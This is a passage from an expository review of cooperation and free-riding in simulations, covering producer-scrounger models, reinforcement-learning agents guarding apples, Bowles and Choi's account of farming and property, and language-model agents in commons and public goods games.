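If agents copy whoever earns more, the group stays at five producers, because producers and free-riders then both earn 0.5. If agents instead try out changes in their own behaviour, the group settles at six. A free-rider that becomes the sixth producer raises its earnings from 0.50 to 0.52, but one that became the seventh would lower them from 0.72 to 0.55. *Enhanced Food Availability can Deteriorate Fitness through Excessive Scrounging* (Vacus and Korman, 2023) analyses a third case, in which every agent produces with the same probability. The paper's formula gives a probability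 of 53 per cent here.

Production stops falling at around half because free-riders compete with one another for the leftovers. As their number grows, each one's portion shrinks quickly, while a producer always keeps its finder's share of 0.4. A lone producer among nine free-riders eats 0.46, so if we add a penalty for producing, as in the farming simulations, at least one agent gains by producing as long as the penalty is below 0.46. Without a finder's share, a lone producer would eat only 0.1, and a much smaller penalty would stop all production.

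Keeping every agent producing requires a far larger finder's share. A single free-rider among nine producers gets half of everything they leave, or 2.7 units, compared with the 1 unit it would get by producing. To remove this incentive, the finder's share has to be at least seven ninths, or about 78 per cent. In the earlier five-agent public goods game, a producer had to keep only one sixth of its harvest, because a free-rider could never take more than a fifth of the rest.

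### When more food leaves everyone worse off

Vacus and Korman also gave the agents two kinds of food. Every agent picks L units of low-hanging fruit, and producers also pick 1 unit from high branches that free-riders don't reach. Each agent eats a fraction s of what it picks and drops the rest, which it shares with the free-riders as before.

With three agents and a finder's share of 0.4, each agent eats 1 + L if they all produce. If one stops, it gets its L units of low fruit plus 0.6(1 + L) from what the other two drop. An agent therefore eats more by stopping when L is greater than two thirds. Above that point, Vacus and Korman's equations give a probability of producing of 5/(1 + L) − 2, until it reaches zero at L = 1.5. Since the group eats everything it picks, each agent eats L plus this probability on average.

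| Low fruit per agent (L) | Probability of producing | Each agent eats, on average | Each would eat if all produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 0.67 | 1 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| 1.24 | 0.23 | 1.47 | 2.24 |
| 1.50 | 0 | 1.50 | 2.50 |
| 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 3.00 |

When low fruit increases from 0.67 to 1.24 units, each agent ends up eating less. An agent that stops producing forgoes 1 unit of high fruit however much low fruit there is, but it now collects more from the producers because they drop more. The loss of high fruit outweighs the extra low fruit over this range.

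A large enough increase in low fruit always leaves the agents better off, as the last row shows. The decline also depends on the finder's share. Vacus and Korman prove that it occurs with three agents for any share below one half, and the same equations give a smaller decline for shares from one half up to two thirds. Above two thirds, more low fruit never reduces what agents eat.

Whether extra food lowers payoffs also depends on whether producers eat any of the food they drop. If only the free-riders eat it, a producer gets s(1 + L) regardless of how many free-riders there are. In a mixed group at equilibrium, everyone earns what a producer earns, so payoffs rise with L. Vacus and Korman prove more generally that extra food can lower payoffs only if a producer's payoff depends on the proportion of free-riders.

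A similar decline occurs in a model of workers who share the proceeds of a project. Production did not decline when a worker's payoff rose in proportion to income, but it could when each additional unit of income brought less benefit. Agents that can eat only a limited amount may behave the same way. If production falls after an experimenter makes crops more nourishing, this does not necessarily mean that the agents have failed to learn.

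### Territory among learning agents

The rules of the producer–scrounger game fix how much a producer keeps. In other simulations, agents have to learn to keep others away. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) describes twelve independent learners that gathered apples from a shared map. "Appropriation" here means taking from a shared stock, rather than securing one's own output.

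Apples grew back faster where more apples remained. An empty spot had a 10 per cent chance of a new apple at each step if more than four apples were nearby, and a 1 per cent chance if only one or two were. If agents ate every apple in an area, none grew there again until the next episode. Agents could also fire a beam that removed another agent from the game for 25 steps. The beam did not change anyone's score directly, but chasing and aiming took time away from eating.

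In one experiment, only one of the twelve agents could use the beam. It learned to drive the others out of part of the map, stayed there and collected more apples than they did. It also generally kept apples plentiful there, while the other eleven ate all the apples on the rest of the map.

The agent with the beam had much the same incentives as an agent living alone. Any apple it left on the tree would help more apples grow, and it would get to eat them. The eleven others had no such assurance, because a neighbour could take whatever they left. In a separate test, an agent alone on its map, like the agent with the beam, learned to harvest without destroying its supply.

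This experiment tests restraint rather than production. The apples grow without any work, so an agent can maintain the supply just by eating less. Perolat and colleagues say they study how agents take from a stock, not how agents provide one.

A territory should also encourage production, since its holder would eat everything it grew. However, production may require an agent to leave the land it is guarding. In Hamon and colleagues' farming simulation, agents own no land and have to fetch water from a single source. A farmer with a territory might lose its crop during the trip. Researchers could test this by giving one farming agent a beam and comparing how much it waters and weeds with and without the beam.

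### Exchange and theft

Agents can also keep food by carrying it. In *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Garbus and Pollack, 2023), four agents collected fruit from one side of a small map and greens from the other. No agent could take food that another was carrying, but anyone could pick up food on the ground. An agent earned 1 point per step when it ate both foods together and 0.1 when it ate only one.

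Wandering in the dark brought a heavy penalty, so the agents learned to gather one kind of food by day and spend the night at a campfire. For tens of thousands of training rounds, they ate only what they had collected themselves while they were there. Eventually they began to trade. Two agents stood one square apart, each dropped half a unit of food, and then they swapped places to pick up what the other had left.

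The researchers took control of individual agents to see whether they could cheat their partners. They tried to grab a partner's food without offering any, and to take back their own offer while the partner was coming for it. Both tricks failed with every pair in the four trials they tested, because the agents stood one square apart, which let the partner retrieve its food in time. Outsiders, however, stole food from seven of the eight pairs at least once.

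In a fifth trial, one agent regularly left some of its greens for a second agent before trading with a third. When the researchers prevented the first agent from leaving food, the second stood in the way and disrupted the trade. Garbus and Pollack compare this to tolerated theft, in which an animal gives up food because defending it would be more trouble than it is worth. Leaving food also let the first agent trade undisturbed. The intervention is good evidence that the gift and the interference were connected, although the researchers ran it in only one trial.

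Garbus and Pollack attribute the trade to the long nights at the campfire, where the same agents met repeatedly and had little else to do. When the researchers removed the penalty for darkness, some agents dropped food they did not need but got almost nothing in return. Each exchange also carried little risk, because agents offered only half a unit of food at a time. An agent lost about 0.5 points if its offer was taken without return and gained about 4.5 from a successful exchange. A farmer with a field of ripe crops has far more food exposed at once and can't pick it all up when a stranger approaches. The plants also appeared on their own each morning, so the agents learned to protect food they had gathered rather than food they had grown.

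### Why the first farmers needed property

Economists have proposed that humans began farming later because it was difficult for farmers to keep what they harvested. Bowles and Choi (2019), in *The Neolithic Agricultural Revolution and the Origins of Private Property*, begin by observing that foraging groups usually share food that someone acquires in large amounts, such as big game or honey. If a group shared a harvest in the same way, the farmer would do all the planting and tending but get only part of the crop.

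In their model, agents meet in pairs. Each brings some food, and they settle who gets it according to one of two strategies:

- An agent with the "Civic" strategy shares equally with anyone who shares, and fights those who have refused to share in the past.
- An agent with the "Bourgeois" strategy keeps the food it acquired and fights to defend it. It usually leaves the other agent's food alone, but contests it with probability m.

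Each side has an even chance of winning a fight. The winner takes the food, worth v, and the loser suffers an injury or other loss of c, which is larger than v. I will call the two types sharers and owners.

Suppose v is 1, c is 2 and m is 0.5. Two sharers each end up with 1 unit, half of their own food and half of the other's. Each agent in a fight gets (1 − 2)/2 = −0.5 on average. A lone owner in a group of sharers always has to fight for its own food, and half the time it also starts a fight over the other agent's food. It therefore averages −0.75, below the 1 unit it would get by sharing.

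Owners do better as they become more common, because they fight one another less. They earn more than sharers once their fraction of the group exceeds

½ + m/2 + v(1 − m)/(2c)

This share is 87.5 per cent in the example and always more than half. Property therefore needs a critical mass, because an agent gains by respecting and defending possessions only if most of the group already does.

Farming adds a second problem. Suppose a forager gathers 1 unit of food, while a farmer sets aside 0.5 units as seed and harvests 1.4. After replacing the seed, the farmer has 0.9 left, slightly less than the forager. Bowles and Choi assume that owners contest crops less often than wild food, because it is clearer who owns a tended crop. Suppose they contest half of wild food but only a tenth of crops. The table shows what an agent gets from its own food, after subtracting any seed.

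| | From foraging | From farming |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone else is a sharer, and the agent shares | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Everyone, including the agent, is an owner | 0.25 | 0.73 |

Among sharers, the farmer gives away half of its harvest but supplies all of the seed. To be better off than by foraging, the farmer would need a net output that exceeds a forager's by more than the seed. In this example, it would have to harvest over 2 units, which leaves over 1.5 after replacing the seed. It would need an even larger harvest if it shared with a whole group instead of one partner. In an earlier draft, *The Neolithic Agricultural Revolution*, Bowles and Choi (2016) note that farming without property would have had to be worthwhile even if the farmer shared the harvest with everyone.

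Among owners, farming is better even though it produces less, because it leads to fewer fights. With these numbers, it becomes the better choice once owners make up about 38 per cent of the group. Farming in turn makes ownership more attractive, because agents have fewer disputes over crops. But both practices are hard to start, because sharers have no reason to farm and a few owners cannot establish property on their own.

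### How a group might make the change

Bowles and Choi allow agents to choose the less rewarding strategy occasionally. In a small group, enough of them might do so at the same time to pass the critical mass by chance. The authors describe four possible outcomes:

1. Enough agents become owners to make farming worthwhile, but too few for ownership to last. They return to sharing, and farming disappears.
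2. Ownership spreads among foragers first, and they then take up farming.
3. Ownership spreads among foragers, but farming still does not pay.
4. There are enough owners to make farming worthwhile, and farming then reduces disputes enough for ownership to spread.

They suggest that settled life made this change more likely. The climate became more stable about 11,700 years ago, which allowed more groups to stay in one place. Settled foragers could own houses and food stores that others could easily recognise as theirs. If this reduced m from 0.5 to 0.1 in our example, the critical mass would fall from 87.5 to 77.5 per cent. Individuals would also be at less of a disadvantage when they first tried ownership, so they would try it more often.

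But fewer disputes over wild food also reduce the advantage of farming. If owners contested wild food 15 per cent of the time instead of 50 per cent, the farmer in our example would do worse than a forager even if everyone in the group were an owner. Settling down therefore makes property more likely but can remove the reason to farm. Bowles and Choi illustrate this third outcome with Native Californians, who owned boats, fishing gear and food stores but did not farm before Europeans arrived.

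In our example, each agent averages 0.7 when everyone owns and farms, compared with 1 among sharing foragers, so the farming group is not better fed. Farming benefits an individual in a group that already has property, and no individual gains by being the only one to return to sharing. Bowles and Choi argue that farming populations later grew faster than foraging ones and displaced many of them, partly because settled families had children at shorter intervals.

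*Coevolution of farming and private property during the early Holocene* (Bowles and Choi, 2013) reported earlier simulations of the process. Farming and property emerged together in these simulations, although this was unlikely to happen in any given group. Yirka (2013), in *Simulations show early farming might have caught on*, reports that farming developed only in communities with established property rights, and that it then expanded rapidly. In the 2019 paper, Bowles and Choi give property a larger role. They consider it unlikely that farming technology led the change or even developed in step with property.

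Their model implies that, in simulations, giving learning agents the ability to guard food may not be enough to start production. An agent that has never farmed has had no crop to practice guarding, so it may lose its first crop and stop farming. Researchers could train agents to guard existing plants first and then check whether they learn to grow more.

### Claims on other people's crops

Anthropologists have seen foragers abandon farming because of demands from their own group. Bowles and Choi recount a case from about half a century ago among the Batek of Malaysia. Two men planted rice in their group's territory, but other members harvested it and felt obliged to share it with everyone, as they did with any large amount of food. The two men gave up farming. Bowles and Choi also cite cases among the !Kung of Botswana, other groups in southern Africa and the Hiwi of Venezuela in which people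 claimed would-be farmers' crops and animals.

The Batek case fits the explanation well, because the rice grew and the men stopped farming it after they lost control of the harvest. The harvesters were following a rule about sharing and may not have been trying to avoid work, but the men could still have lost their incentive to farm, as a producer among free-riders would. These groups also lived in the twentieth century, some of them near farmers, so they show that sharing can discourage farming, but not that it did so 12,000 years ago.

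Bowles and Choi find further support in data on 870 small societies. About 23 per cent got at most 15 per cent of their food from farming and herding, and another 23 per cent got at least 85 per cent. Only 21 per cent were in the broad middle range of 35 to 65 per cent. We would expect this if foraging and farming each tended to sustain themselves, but differences in land and climate could also push societies towards one or the other.

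### Objections to the property explanation

Bowles and Choi argue against the simplest alternative explanation, that people started farming because it produced more food for their work. In their estimates for 15 crops grown with simple methods and for five foraging populations, the crops yielded 63 per cent as many calories per hour as wild foods. The foragers mostly lived on poor land that farmers did not want, so the comparison may understate what foraging could provide. But it relies on a few recent populations, and Bowles and Choi accept that it can't rule out an early advantage for farming.

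Their stronger argument is that people started farming independently only perhaps a dozen times, although foragers knew how plants grew and many lived on suitable land. Parts of Australia could support crops grown in nearby New Guinea, yet Australians continued to forage. If farming had generally been much more productive than foraging, many more groups should have taken it up once the climate allowed it.

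Other researchers have suggested that a harsher climate crowded people into a few good places, where some turned to farming. Bowles and Choi answer that the earliest well-dated farming came after the climate had improved. But they acknowledge that people could have gathered in rich places for other reasons, so crowding might still have mattered.

Farming in southwest Asia began about 6,000 years before the region's first states, which Bowles and Choi cite as evidence against another possible explanation, that powerful leaders forced people to settle and farm. Early villages such as Abu Hureyra, in modern Syria, also show no sign of a ruling class that could have forced people to farm.

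The size of these villages is a harder problem for the model. A dozen people might all change their behaviour by chance, but a hundred families almost certainly would not. Bowles and Choi suggest that larger communities discussed the matter and agreed on new rules. This is plausible, but it replaces the model's chance process with a collective decision that the model does not describe.

The model also leaves out different rules for different foods. A group could share meat and wild honey while letting farmers keep their crops. Bowles and Choi note that some recent foragers share hunted food more widely than food they have bought or produced. At Çatalhöyük, a settlement in Anatolia about 9,000 years ago, people kept farmed food in private stores and displayed the remains of hunts in more public spaces. If groups could adopt such exceptions easily, they would not need to give up sharing before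 they began to farm. Bowles and Choi respond that people might then argue over which foods counted as farmed, since foragers often tend wild plants too, but they have not modelled such disputes.

### What exclusion costs

Guarding food takes effort that could have gone into producing it. In the five-agent public goods game with r = 3, suppose a producer can secure all of its harvest by giving up 1 further unit. If all five produce and nobody guards, each nets 2. If one agent starts guarding, it keeps its own 3 units and still receives 2.4 from the others, so it nets 3.4. If all five guard, each nets 1.

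Guarding therefore prevents collapse, because an idle agent gets nothing when everyone else guards. But a group that guards is worse off than a group of producers who can trust one another. In this example, agents will produce and guard as long as guarding takes less than 2 units. If it takes more, they do better by not producing, even though the plants are just as productive.

Perolat and colleagues found a similar conflict between individual and group interests when more agents could use the beam. In one analysis, they compared policies that used it with policies that did not. An agent earned more by using the beam whatever the others did, but the average payoff was highest when five of the twelve agents used it.

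The beam did help preserve the apples. On an open map where everyone could fire, the agents at first learned to gather so quickly that they stripped the trees, and they ended up with less than half the apples they had gathered when moving at random. They then learned to shoot one another more often, and the harvest recovered. With several agents out of the game at any time, fewer were left to eat the apples. Where food depends on work, the same fighting could reduce the harvest, because removing agents would also remove workers.

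Exclusion can also divide food very unevenly. Perolat and colleagues built maps with walled areas and gave all twelve agents the beam. Inequality was greater when each area had a single entrance than when areas had several entrances or no walls. The first agent to learn how to defend an area could take most of the food for a long time. On a map where one area was richer than the others, the other agents never caught up with that first agent.

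An agent that keeps others from its crop protects the result of its own work, but one that holds all the good land also prevents others from producing. According to *The economics of early inequality*, almost all humans lived in small, mobile foraging bands 15,000 years ago, and these bands were probably highly egalitarian. Over the next 10,000 years, societies emerged in which hereditary elites controlled access to land and often lived much better than commoners.

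## Language-model agents in mixed groups

Most agents in earlier experiments changed their behaviour because training adjusted their neural networks over many thousands of rounds. A language-model agent usually keeps the same network throughout a simulation, and its behaviour changes mainly because the text it receives changes. At each step, it receives the rules, recent events and perhaps its own notes, and replies with an action.

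Experimenters can make an agent selfish by adding a sentence to its instructions. This controls the agent less tightly than a fixed policy does, because the model may interpret the sentence loosely. The r/N rule still gives agents the incentive to free-ride, but no training process pushes them to act on it. A model may also recognise a well-known game from its training data and repeat what people have written about it.

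### A lake with altruistic and selfish villagers

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, compared all-altruistic, all-selfish and half-and-half groups of language models that fished in a shared lake. To make it harder for the models to rely on remembered strategies, they did not give them a payoff formula. The fish reproduce on their own, so the experiment tests restraint rather than production. Each round has four steps:

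1. Each agent chooses how much effort to put into fishing, from 0 to 1. Its catch is proportional to its effort and to the number of fish in the lake. It eats a fixed amount and saves the rest.
2. Each agent sees how much effort others made and how much they have saved. It may then pay to fine one of them.
3. Each agent rewrites its personal strategy and proposes a policy for the community.
4. The agents vote on the proposals, and everyone sees the winning policy in the next round.

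A run ends when the first agent starves, when the fish are nearly gone, or after 50 rounds. A stock of R fish grows by gR(1 − R/K) per round, where K is the lake's capacity. The growth rate g is 0.2 in the harsh setting and 0.6 in the rich one. With a capacity of 300 fish, the stock grows fastest at 150, adding 15 fish per round in the harsh setting and 45 in the rich one. Shared among ten agents, that is 1.5 or 4.5 fish each.

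Short sentences gave the agents their dispositions. An altruistic agent might start with the strategy of sharing the fish fairly, and a selfish one with the strategy of taking as much as possible before others did. Gupta and colleagues tested seven models and ran each combination of model, group and setting ten times.

| Models | Harsh lake | Rich lake |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o | Altruistic groups lasted longer | About 30 rounds, whatever the starting strategies |
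| DeepSeek-R1 | Altruistic groups lasted longer | Often all 50 rounds, especially in selfish groups |
| Smaller models | Early collapse, whatever the starting strategies | Selfish groups often lasted longer |

The mix of altruistic and selfish agents accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation in survival time in each setting. The choice of model accounted for 6 per cent in the harsh lake and 28 per cent in the rich one. In the harsh lake, the effect of the mix also depended on the model, and this interaction accounted for a further 11 per cent.

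Selfish groups could outlast altruistic ones in the rich lake because some altruists fished too little and starved while there were still fish to catch. A short survival time is therefore not evidence of over-harvesting, let alone free-riding. Groups that were half selfish and half altruistic did best in the rich lake when the agents followed simple programmed rules, but not consistently when language models controlled them.

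With three of the models, Gupta and colleagues also removed the vote, the information about other agents' results, or both. Groups with neither lasted 16 rounds on average, groups that only saw others' results lasted 18, and groups that could only vote lasted 27. The published averages imply that groups with both lasted about 23 rounds. Seeing others' results may have made groups that could vote collapse sooner, perhaps because agents imitated whoever had just caught the most fish.

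Among the groups that could only vote, those that began with all-selfish agents lasted 38 rounds on average, well above the average of 27. Agents given a selfish starting sentence evidently did not remain free-riders. They rewrote their strategies every round and saw the community's policy, so a group that started half selfish may not have stayed that way. Keeping each agent's personal strategy fixed would show how much the mix matters when it stays constant.

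### Whether a selfish minority is enough

The smallest selfish share in these mixed groups was one half, so the experiment did not test a selfish minority. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) covers groups of 4 to 256 agents and a full range of mixtures. The researchers instructed language models to write either "Collective" or "Selfish" strategies, first in words and then as programs. The programs then played the games, which made large groups practical.

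In one game, n agents draw on a shared stock S. Each round, a restrained agent takes S/(2n) and a greedy one takes twice that, S/n. The remaining stock, S′, then grows by 2S′(1 − S′/k), up to the capacity k. If a fraction c of the group is restrained and no agent changes its behaviour, the stock settles at (3c − 2)/c² of capacity, or at zero if c is two thirds or less.

| Greedy agents | Stock in the long run | Group's harvest per round |
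|---|---|---|
| None | 100% of capacity | 50% of capacity |
| 10% | 86% | 48% |
| 20% | 63% | 38% |
| 25% | 44% | 28% |
| 30% | 20% | 13% |
| One third or more | 0 | 0 |

A greedy minority of one third is therefore enough to destroy this resource if the others do not respond. Near that threshold the decline is slow, so some stock would remain after the 20 rounds that Willis and colleagues used.

Their public goods game has no such threshold. With a multiplication factor of 2, each agent that stops contributing reduces the group's total payoff by 1, but the remaining contributions are as productive as before. A selfish minority can end production only if the other agents stop contributing too.

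The programs the models wrote can respond to what others did in earlier rounds, so they don't necessarily behave like the fixed agents in these calculations. Willis and colleagues found that group payoffs differed greatly between models. They also simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and instruction of a user with a higher payoff. In larger groups, most users ended up with Selfish strategies and payoffs were low, as in the earlier examples where agents copied the highest earners.

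A single agent among four can do more damage if it can choose how much to take. *The Subtle Art of Defection* (Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested this in GovSim, a 2024 simulation in which groups of language models often used up a shared resource. When every agent cooperated, groups of GPT-5 mini or GPT-4.1 mini lasted the full 12 rounds in every run. With one uncooperative agent, the GPT-5 mini groups lasted 6.0 rounds on average and the GPT-4.1 mini groups lasted 5.2.

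One selfish agent in four can therefore be enough to cause collapse. But the uncooperative agent in these runs followed a detailed plan for exploiting the others, which could include deception or threats. An agent only told to be selfish might do less harm. Some groups also failed without an uncooperative agent. All-cooperative groups of Llama 3.3 70B lasted 8 rounds on average, compared with 2 when one agent was uncooperative, and groups of Mistral 7B lasted about one round in both cases.

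### Groups that write their own rules

Agents might be able to stop over-harvesting by passing binding laws. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) added lawmaking to the GovSim fishery. Five agents could write laws as short computer programs that limited catches, imposed penalties, moved resources between accounts or expelled a member. The simulation tested each proposal before the agents voted on it. A law that won a majority stayed in force for the rest of the run.

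Each agent needed 7 units of fish per round, so the group of five needed 35. After each harvest the remaining stock doubled, up to the lake's capacity, so a full lake could supply half its capacity every round. This was 50 units under abundance. Under what Rehm calls fatal scarcity, the capacity fell to 56, so the lake could supply only 28 units per round, exactly enough for four agents.

Eight models each played five runs in every setting. Rehm counted a run as a success if the group completed all 12 rounds and nobody starved, even if the agents had expelled someone.

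| Setting | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Fatal scarcity | 0% | 2.5% |

The improvement under abundance is promising but uncertain. Among matched pairs of runs, only the run with laws succeeded in 12 pairs, and only the run without laws succeeded in 3, but the difference was not statistically significant after Rehm corrected for six comparisons.

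Under fatal scarcity, a group that relied on fishing alone could avoid starvation only by expelling someone, and the agents rarely agreed to do so. Across all settings, only 1.6 per cent of proposals to expel an agent passed when the preview named the agent, compared with 35 per cent of proposals to limit catches. Rehm also asked models to vote repeatedly on versions of the same law. They approved it 8 per cent of the time when it would remove a named agent at once, and 55 per cent when the removal would happen only in a future crisis.

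Success rose to 27.5 per cent when the group started with a treasury of 100 units. This could cover the final shortfall of 7 units per round for 14 rounds, although the agents still had to pass a law to distribute it. All five agents remained in ten of the eleven successful runs. Extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before it answers, also raised success to 27.5 per cent, but all eleven successful groups in that condition removed members.

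Under fatal scarcity, the lake could not have fed five agents for long however restrained they were, so the failures there are not evidence of free-riding. The failures under abundance are more informative, because almost half the groups without laws failed even though the lake could supply 50 units and the group needed only 35.

### Paying into a common pool

Public goods games are closer to food production, because there is nothing to share until someone contributes. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven agents played for 15 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens per round and decided how many to contribute, and the contributions were multiplied by 1.6.

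If all seven agents were in the same group, an agent that contributed all 20 tokens lost about 15 compared with contributing nothing, but each agent would gain 12 if everyone contributed all their tokens. Before contributing, agents chose between a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another and a group without that option. The instructions explained the rules but didn't give the agents a goal.

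These are some of the results, where free-riding means contributing 5 tokens or fewer:

| Model | Average contribution | Free-riding |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 51% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning (one run) | 12.6 | 30% |

The first two are conventional models, and the rest are reasoning models. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are worse at sustaining cooperation. Contributions by o1-mini eventually fell to zero, although nobody had told any agent to be selfish. Each group appears to have contained copies of a single model, so cooperation failed among agents that started with the same disposition, rather than because free-riders joined them.

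The results are weaker evidence that reasoning itself causes free-riding, because the conventional and reasoning models also differed in other ways. o3-mini's average contribution rose when it used more reasoning, but the high setting had only one run, in which the agents alternated between contributing and holding back.

Pressure to survive does not by itself create a public goods problem. In *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026), agents spend energy whenever they generate text and earn it by answering questions correctly. The reward goes to the agents that answer correctly, and an agent that gives energy away chooses who receives it. An agent can depend on gifts, but it can't take what another has earned, so the simulation does not test free-riding on shared production.

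### Language models in the orchard

Clean Up, the river-and-orchard game described earlier, is a closer parallel to farming. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) had teams of five language-model agents play a harder version in which the agents first had to discover which pairs of tools removed which kinds of waste. Each team played five trials of 400 steps on the same map, and its members could carry notes from one trial to the next. The researchers told each agent that only the apples it ate itself would count.

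The researchers first tested each of eight models on three maps, in teams of identical agents. They calculated an "effective number of cleaners" to measure how widely a team shared the cleaning. This number is 1 divided by the sum of the agents' squared shares of the work. It equals 5 if all five agents do the same amount, and 2 if two agents do half each. For nearly every model, it fell over the five trials.

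Guo and colleagues also counted the total waste removed, because a drop in the number of cleaners could mean only that agents had specialised. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B kept cleaning at a high level, and their harvests held up. Teams of GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cleaned less in later trials and ate fewer apples, which suggests free-riding. Extended reasoning does not explain the difference, because every one of the eight models except DeepSeek used it.

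The agents' notes suggest how free-riding developed. In one trial, a GPT-6 Luna agent ate 39 apples without entering the river, while a teammate cleared 49 patches of waste and ate none. The first agent noted that staying in the orchard had worked well. Since agents did not see one another's scores, it could easily attribute its harvest to staying in the orchard rather than to its teammates' cleaning. Notes like this can change an agent's behaviour after a single trial, whereas a reinforcement learner may need thousands of trials.

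Guo and colleagues then put five different models together. Claude Opus 5.5 did a growing share of the cleaning, while DeepSeek and Qwen almost stopped. The mixed team still collected more apples than every single-model team except the all-Claude one. Claude ate far fewer apples than it had in the all-Claude team, and the models that cleaned least gained the most from joining the mixed team. In this group, free-riding made the division of food less equal but did not end production.

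In another test, all five agents ran GPT-6 Luna, but the researchers told some to care about the whole group and others to care only about their own score. A selfish agent among four cooperators earned more than the members of an all-cooperative group. But a lone cooperator also earned more than the members of an all-selfish group, because apples grow only if someone cleans. So an agent may have reason to keep producing even when everyone else free-rides.

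Restraint was harder to sustain when Guo and colleagues tested the models in an orchard where, as in the study by Perolat and colleagues, a patch that agents strip bare stays bare. Every team of identical agents emptied the orchard before the trial ended, although the all-Claude teams took much longer than the others. In the mixed team, Claude stopped leaving apples to regrow and wrote in one note, "Leaving apples there to regrow is futile. Eat fast." The mixed team emptied the orchard about as quickly as teams without Claude.

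A lone cooperator has more influence in the river game than in the orchard game. An agent that cleans the river makes more apples grow and can eat some of them even if nobody helps. In the orchard, leaving an apple on the tree helps only if the others leave it there too.
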